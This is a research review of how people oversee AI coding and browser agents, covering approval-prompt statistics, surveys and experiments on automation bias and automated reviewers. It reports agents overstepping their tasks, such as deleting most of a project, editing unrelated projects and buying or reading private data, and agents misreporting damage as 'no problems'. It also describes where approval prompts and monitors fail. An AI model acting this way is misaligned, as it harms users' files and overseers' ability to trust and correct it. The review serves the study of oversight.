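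Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as greater scrutiny of plans. That may be right, but users would probably reject plans more often even if they read everything. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, and users can reject it simply to have it changed, whereas a single command usually carries out an approach they have already chosen.

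Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. A model classified each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). People who leave the execution to the agent have fewer grounds for rejecting a particular command. They also have more commands than plans to judge, because each instruction led to about ten actions on average.

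### Actions that run without a prompt

The 97% covers only actions that produced a prompt. Users can avoid prompts with an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command that matches a pattern. A rule might permit only a code formatter, or it might permit any command that starts with "python". Anthropic considers the latter practically equivalent to permitting everything, since a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

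As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar interpreters. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. The share with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

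Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode (Claude Code's auto-approve setting) or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure probably includes people with very different habits, since someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as someone who always works without prompts. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, better indicates how often people give up individual approval altogether.

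The approval rate leaves out actions that run without a prompt. Suppose a developer runs four sessions, each with 100 actions that would normally need approval. One session is in bypass mode, and allow-rules cover half of the actions in the other three. The developer sees 150 prompts, and the other 250 actions run without anyone considering them individually. At a rejection rate of 3%, the developer rejects four or five actions, or about 1% of the 400.

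A developer may think through the risks once, decide that an agent working on a disposable copy of a project can do little harm, and set up a broad approval rule. But the rule also covers actions the developer did not have in mind. If the developer allows all Python commands in order to run some tests, the same rule lets the agent run a Python script that deletes customer accounts.

One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace when asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cursor user who disabled the editor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

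### More auto-approval, but also more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users use auto-approve more often than new ones, according to Anthropic's February study. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

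One interpretation is that oversight declines with experience because people get used to the agent working well, tire of the approval prompts and turn them off. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

Anthropic favours another reading, in which users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

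Approving every action would also take experts more time per instruction than novices, which gives them a practical reason to change methods. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, one instruction typically set off about five actions if the user appeared to be a novice at the task and twelve if the user appeared to be an expert. The agents that Anthropic's customers run through its API showed a similar pattern, with some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

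The rise in interruptions is evidence that some experienced users still watch the agent, but it doesn't show that the people who turn off prompts are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns are in auto-approved sessions, where they interrupt 5% of turns, the same rate as new users. If they interrupt 11.7% of their other turns, their overall rate is still 9%. All the extra interruptions would come from sessions in which users still approve actions by hand.

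In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of the interruptions look like attempts to steer the work rather than to prevent dangerous actions.

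Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of 203 coding-agent users, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Users can also interrupt too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long. Even an attentive user may not have time to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second. A permission prompt at least holds the action until the user decides.

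It is also unclear how much individual users change as they gain experience. The February study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the results. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the trend may have come from people discovering a setting they would always have preferred.

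### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who said they did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files and secrets such as passwords to 36% for accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Overall, 64% of people often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is much higher than the figure for any single type because one such habit is enough for a person to be counted. If the habits were unrelated, about 81% of people would have at least one, even if every type had the lowest rate, 21%. The lower actual figure suggests that the habits cluster, with some people often approving many types of action without close review and others doing so for none.

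Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), but the sample is too small to rule out a real one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% lower odds of often approving actions this way among the careful reviewers to 42% higher odds.

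Developers who inspected the added and removed lines of code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changed lines gives people something concrete to check before they approve. People who inspect changes may also be more careful in general.

Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge or concerns. Heavy use could explain this difference even if awareness has no effect, because heavy users are likely to hear about more incidents and also face more prompts.

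Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those aware of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). But two daily users can see very different numbers of prompts, and the survey did not measure workload or type of task. The order of events is also unknown, and some developers may have learned about the risks from an incident their own loose approvals caused.

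Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not appear to compensate with other safeguards. The researchers found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest may find it hard to trace a hastily approved action afterwards.

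The survey is a poor basis for estimating how common these habits are among developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific, and offered $6 for a valid response. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions they received. Most of those they excluded (251) came from the social media and referral group and took less than 13 minutes, which the researchers considered a sign of careless or fraudulent answers. This cutoff may also have removed some honest people who answered quickly. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

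All the answers are self-reports, and people may play down habits that sound irresponsible. Approving an action "without close review" can also include reading it quickly, since a developer who has approved the same test command a hundred times can recognise it at a glance. Wu and colleagues therefore treat such approvals as a habit rather than a mistake. They did not ask about allow-rules, so respondents may have differed in which actions triggered an approval prompt.

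Salerno and colleagues, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, asked more directly about reading in their 18 interviews and their survey of 115 practitioners. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission requests:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skimmed them;
- 31.8% checked which file a request named;
- 25.2% focused on the command or title;
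- 20.6% approved by default.

Respondents could choose several answers, since many people read some requests and skim others. The percentages do not show what share of requests anyone reads. The 20.6% figure is the closest the survey comes to showing how many respondents admit to approving requests without reading them.

Of these respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In the interviews, one practitioner said the requests were worrying at first, but the agent kept asking for similar permissions: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third practitioner often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. These accounts suggest that people approve requests with little thought partly out of fatigue, but also because of deadlines and because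 the requests are familiar, which is a reasonable response.

About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests more carefully if the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so if a request was unexpected. If those answers are accurate, the requests people approve without reading are mostly for actions that matter less. But people have to notice that a request is unusual before they decide to read it carefully, and those who approve by default may not notice.

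The survey answers also varied with the wording of the question. 70.1% of respondents said they generally paid close attention to permissions, although only 47.7% had said they read requests carefully. The team recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions.

In Salerno's survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Wu's, 21% said they often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. Both results could be accurate despite the apparent conflict, because the samples differ. One person could also give both answers, since someone with a firm rule against sharing passwords can still approve a request without noticing that the file contains one.

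The limits people say they want are stricter than these approval habits suggest. *You Shall Not Pass!*, the survey of 448 Microsoft developers, used three language models to sort 1,535 written answers by the most autonomy each developer would give AI on a task. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that needed the developer's approval. In the other 26%, it could go ahead without needing approval, including 16% in which the developer wanted little or no involvement.

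These answers describe what developers want over the next one to three years and don't show how they behave at a permission prompt. A preference for sign-off protects a project only if people examine what they approve. The developers were also more willing to give up the final decision on demanding tasks. Anthropic similarly found less human involvement in complex work. Those may be the tasks where an independent check is most useful and hardest to do.

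### When reading the prompt is not enough

Even a user who reads an approval prompt in full may not learn what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports, mainly from GitHub, involved 13 tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some described actual damage, while others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

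The researchers found that the user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had auto-approved the action. In 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action, and a few cases involved both problems. The model or the surrounding software also contributed to many of the 105 cases.

Some approval prompts are hard to understand because they show too much code. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt contained a shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. The user had to read the whole script to confirm a one-word edit. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the file-editing command used in the script, so a user tired of reading could approve future edits at the same time.

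A short command can be even less informative. "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in "setup.py", but it looks like a routine installation step, and the prompt shows the file's name without its contents. A request to run the faulty clean-up script also leaves out the script's code.

Sometimes even opening the file that a command names would not reveal the danger. The command "cargo build" compiles a Rust program, along with any outside packages it uses. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious package could use this step to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and change their shell settings. The user would see only an ordinary build command, and would have to inspect the code of every package to find the danger beforehand.

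In other cases, the danger is visible but easy to miss. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. A user who knew this could have spotted the mistake in the command, but one who remembered only that the agent was removing a stray file might well have approved it.

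The agent may not warn the user after it causes damage. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one case, the agent erased a file and immediately stated that no problems had occurred. A user who approves a harmful action (a commission error) and relies on the agent to report damage can therefore also miss the damage (an omission error).

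In the reports that showed whether the damage could be reversed, 40% of cases involved at least some loss that the user could not undo, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. These proportions probably exaggerate how serious a typical mistake is, because people are more likely to report a lost project than a file they restored in seconds. The collection also does not count harmless actions, so it cannot show how often approvals lead to harm.

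Reading a prompt is less worthwhile when the prompt contains little information. In the earlier calculation, spending a minute reading a deletion command was just worthwhile, assuming that reading catches 80% of the errors. If the prompt shows only the name of a script, reading it might catch 5%, and the average saving falls from 1.15 minutes to about four seconds. A user who approves such a prompt almost at once therefore loses little. Opening the script could reveal the error, but a user who only reads the prompt, however carefully, may know no more about the deletion than one who approves by default.

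## How many harmful actions do human approvers catch in experiments?

In the largest experiment on permission prompts, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. In a smaller one, people who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond what they had requested. The researchers had classified the actions in these experiments beforehand, unlike those in approval logs, so they could count every bad action that people approved. A catch here means rejecting the action at the prompt, so the catch rate is 100% minus the false acceptance rate.

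### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In its August 2026 post making auto mode the default, Anthropic describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

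Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 16%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the human approved, while humans blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

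| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### What a human adds to the automated reviewer

Requiring both the reviewer and the human to allow a command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The human would add one catch for about every 175 dangerous commands. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer roughly 175,000 prompts for each extra catch. At five seconds per prompt, that would take over 240 hours.

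The benefit is small partly because humans and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Humans caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If their misses had been unrelated, humans would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

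Letting a human overrule the reviewer could do much more damage. If the testers had made the final decision on all 937 blocked commands, and had decided as they did in the test, they would have approved 800. The reviewer and the testers together would have stopped only 137, about 13% of all the dangerous commands. This is a worst case, because after a block Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed and only sometimes asks the user. People may also read a prompt that follows a block more carefully, because it is rarer and more suspicious than an ordinary one.

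### Does the result apply to developers at work?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and it published only a summary, which doesn't list the commands or describe how it chose them. The reviewer specifically targets irreversible and destructive actions, so a set of clearly dangerous commands probably gives it an advantage. But obvious dangers should be easier for humans to catch too, which makes their low catch rate more striking.

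No other team seems to have published a replication of the test with human approvers, and outside coverage has added little. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the figures without testing them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe, but points out that the AI reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

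It is also unclear how much the testers knew about the commands they were approving. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text and as developers in the caption of its chart, as Willison reproduces it. An experienced developer who approves a command that wipes a disk has probably not read it, but someone who rarely uses a command line might read every word and still not recognize the danger. That mistake would come from a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias.

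The testers also had little or nothing to lose from a destructive command, because they were working in a disposable environment, so it could be reasonable to click through and finish the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking its work less when little was at stake or when they were in a hurry. Developers working on their own code might therefore have caught more harmful actions. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

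Developers may not review actions more closely when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

Anthropic offers some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred in each mode overall.

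Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but the late group could also have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner and those who read every prompt may never get that far. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Following the same people through several dangerous commands would better separate the two explanations, although anyone who noticed the first would probably be on guard for the next.

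The most important missing number is how often testers rejected sound commands. Suppose they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in everyday use. A dangerous command would then have been about four and a half times as likely to be rejected as a sound one, which would mean at least some testers could tell the difference. After 50 prompts, however, the 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands would be barely above the rate for sound ones. If testers rejected 13.6% of all commands, sound or dangerous, the prompts would have given no useful protection. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sound commands the automated reviewer blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer can reach any catch rate by blocking enough commands.

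Salerno and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they arise. Anthropic's test shows what the testers decided, but not whether they read the command, misunderstood it or assumed the test environment was safe.

### A simulated day with an assistant that oversteps

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested US residents without professional software backgrounds, 113 of whom remained after exclusions. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting the main data. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and drafting an itinerary. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach.

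Participants worked under one of three arrangements. The first group approved or denied every action. The second group had an automated reviewer that let eight actions run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The reviewer could not block actions. The third group set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule allowed the action, required the participant's approval each time, or prohibited it. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

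| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when shown in a prompt | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

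Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then later recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the extra recruits did not create the result. Only 16 of these participants wrote rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with the day's tasks, which required no access to private data. The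 participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule, so choosing "ask" was understandable.

The rules reduced the number of prompts, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, participants did not reliably save time compared with approving every action. Outcomes under the rules matched people's earlier stated preferences no better than outcomes under automated review. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

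In the automated-review group, participants could overrule the reviewer, which had held back every case of overreach. The instructions told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, but they still approved 46.1% of the overreach. People who saw every action approved 40.3%, and the small difference between the two groups could be chance. If the reviewer had blocked the ten actions it held back instead of asking about them, no overreach would have got through, but the assistant would also have failed to complete three of the 11 required actions, including booking the airport ride.

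Approval in this study is not always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, whether or not the action was harmful or the participant happened to like the idea. The approval rates for the individual actions make the difference clear:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
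| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Participants who approved every action individually let through 40% of the overreach, or 32% if we exclude a phone call to confirm their flight, which few people would object to. More than a third of this group approved permanently deleting a work record, which is harder to see as a harmless convenience.

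Some participants also approved kinds of actions they had earlier said they would never permit. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts involved a kind of overreach for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or they may have stopped applying their own standard. It isn't possible to tell which from Yan's data.

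### Why the 66.8% does not show that rules cause approval

Participants who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. This doesn't show that writing rules made people more willing to approve overreach, because the three groups' percentages cover different sets of decisions. Every participant in the other two groups saw all seven overreach actions. Participants in the rules group saw an action only if their own rule for that category was "ask". People who had chosen "never" got no prompt, and they were probably the ones most likely to say no.

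Suppose 40 of 100 people would approve an action and 60 would deny it. If 30 of those 60 write a "never" rule, only 70 people see the prompt. The same 40 approve it, so the approval rate rises from 40% to 57% although nobody has become more permissive. Yan's analysis adjusts for which action people saw and in what order, but the adjustment can't recover the decisions that the rules removed.

This selection probably explains only part of the difference. The "never" rules removed 31 overreach actions and the "allow" rules another 15. If participants had seen prompts for all of these and decided as their rules indicated, the group would have approved 148 of 245, or 60.4%. That is still 20 points above the group that was prompted for every action. The remaining gap restates the main blocking result, and it applies to the whole arrangement, because people who wrote rules also saw fewer prompts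 and went through an extra step before the day began. They may have relaxed because they thought their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not test this or any other explanation.

### Why the human catch rates differ so much

The catch rate was 13.6% in Anthropic's test and about 60% when Yan's participants had to review every action. The number of prompts can explain only a small part of this gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared, but even the testers who saw it early caught only about 17%. Within Yan's study, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18.

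How often a bad action appeared probably matters more. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, which is about 2% of prompts for someone who had already answered 50. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions (39%) were overreach, and under automated review they made up seven of the ten prompts. Participants who had to review every action also denied about 6% of the required ones, so they rejected more than a quarter of all their prompts. Denying an action was therefore much more routine for them than it is for a Claude Code user who rejects 3% of prompts.

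The simulated-flight experiment falls between the two. Six of the aid's 94 directives (6%) were wrong, and the students rejected about 35% of the wrong ones. This order fits the idea that rare errors are easier to miss, but the three experiments differ in so many other ways that it is only weak evidence.

Yan's participants also had a clearer idea than Anthropic's testers of what to look for. Five of the eight questions Yan's participants answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user hadn't requested, such as buying an optional extra or reading private messages. Anthropic's testers had no such warning. Six of the seven overreach actions in Yan's experiment resembled something in those questions. The exception, the call to the airport, was the one people approved most often. That may be because the questions hadn't prepared them for it, but its harmlessness is at least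 as good an explanation.

Participants in Yan's study also had no task other than approving actions, and the instructions compared this to supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers believed they were in a coding study, and the coding presumably competed for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts that people monitor less when this happens.

The descriptions of the actions differed as well. Yan's prompts stated the action in plain language, with the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved, and kept the technical name of the tool behind a "more info" icon. A user needs no special knowledge to understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger from the command. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval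 prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a view of the changed lines.

A controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the idea that visible signs of trouble help people catch problems, although it tested faulty code, not dangerous actions. Thirty-six participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes had a defect that made those checks fail. Participants readily spotted the defects that made checks fail but often missed those that passed, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence that did expose it.

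The two studies also differ in what counts as a catch. Someone can deny a $25 lounge pass because they don't want to spend the money, without noticing that the assistant has exceeded its instructions. To reject a destructive command, a person usually has to recognise the danger or at least find the command odd. Part of Yan's 60% may therefore reflect ordinary preferences about money and privacy, which had no equivalent in Anthropic's test.

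Anthropic's test more closely matches the work of developers using a coding agent, where harmful actions are probably rare, prompts are numerous and most prompts show commands. Its 13.6% could still underestimate the share of harmful actions that people catch when working on code they care about. Neither experiment varied only the frequency of harmful actions or only the wording of prompts, so how much each contributes to the gap between the results is unknown.

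## Does the same bias appear with browser agents and clinical order systems?

People accept wrong results from browser agents and follow wrong alerts in prescribing software, even when they could check them on the same screen. In one experiment, medical students withheld a safe drug after 64% of false alerts. Most studies of browser agents are small, and in nearly all of this research people saw far more errors than a developer probably does. The research is therefore better evidence of how people come to accept an error than of how often they do so at work.

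### Three studies of a browser agent

A browser agent clicks, types and reads web pages for a user. One such agent, Magentic-UI, shows the user its plan, a written log of its actions and a live view of the browser. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice the agent's mistakes in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

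In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

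The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items and the participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Another decided, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

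Of the 31 results, 16 were wrong, but this is not a false acceptance rate, because some participants knew that something was missing or uncertain. For example, one was happy with a list of five out of six recipes. The study also had no group that did the tasks by hand, so it cannot show how many mistakes people would have made without the agent.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong result

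In the second study, participants judged results that the agent had already produced, two thirds of them wrong, using different summaries of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty.

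Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. For the aquarium, the plan is to find the prices, add up the daily tickets for four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. Suppose the agent guesses $20 for a youth ticket that costs $25. The plan and the arithmetic are still correct, but the saving comes out $20 too low. Someone who checks only whether they would have done it the same way will miss the wrong price.

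Looking at the process still helps people catch some errors. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether the writer of a review had a child. An outline of the process shows when a step is missing but usually not when a number inside a step is wrong.

For the third study, the researchers redesigned the display to list the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross and linked to the evidence in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants who recognised an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants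 missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with the old display and the same number with the new one, so the false acceptance rate stayed at 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct results, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

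The green ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so any requirement it wrongly reported as met still got a tick. With 12 participants, the time saving could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for higher confidence is only slightly stronger. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so they might miss more errors there.

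### Trust in flawed plans

A larger experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one before an agent carries it out. The 248 participants were given six everyday tasks and a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than current agents use. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed and three were sound. Only some participants could edit the plans. Separately, some approved or corrected each step as the assistant carried it out, while others let it run alone.

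The table covers the two groups that could not edit the plans. Where the groups' trust differed, it gives both percentages.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, user approved each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80% and 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% and 89% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% and 97% | 44% | 42% |
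| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% and 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84% and 87% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the sound ones, so their trust did not depend on the quality of the plan. The flawed plan for the credit card usually led to a correct result, but the one for exchanging currency never did. It put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left out a transaction. The tutorial had explained that limit, yet at least 80% still trusted the plan.

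He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, as debugging does. Editing did not improve the match between trust and quality on any task. A few people repaired the currency plan by editing it, and 10% to 13% then got a correct result. But people also made sound plans worse. On the alarm task, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among those who let the assistant run alone.

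Approving each step clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could correct that choice, but only 23% ended with a correct result. Of the 124 people who approved steps, 114 changed or commented on at least one action, so most did not simply click through. Active involvement is therefore weak evidence that a user will find an important error.

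### What people see when they watch an agent

Supervising an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites that each contained a dark pattern, a design that steers people toward something they may not want. One example is a pre-ticked box that agrees to share personal data. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing the other eight. They could approve Operator's actions by letting a recording continue, or object by skipping it.

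Participants avoided the dark pattern more often when watching Operator than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text reports better results in 14 tasks, apparently counting the ties. Each avoidance rate is based on only about a dozen people.

Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, by stopping the task when Operator did something unexpected. They reported noticing no deceptive design in 66% of cases when overseeing Operator and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator chose. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

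Some of this avoidance was probably due to Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a human, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, participants' avoidance rates were at least 91% for the patterns Operator had already avoided, but between 25% and 82% for those it asked about. Oversight was weakest when participants had to make the decision themselves, although in four of those five tasks they still did better than people working alone.

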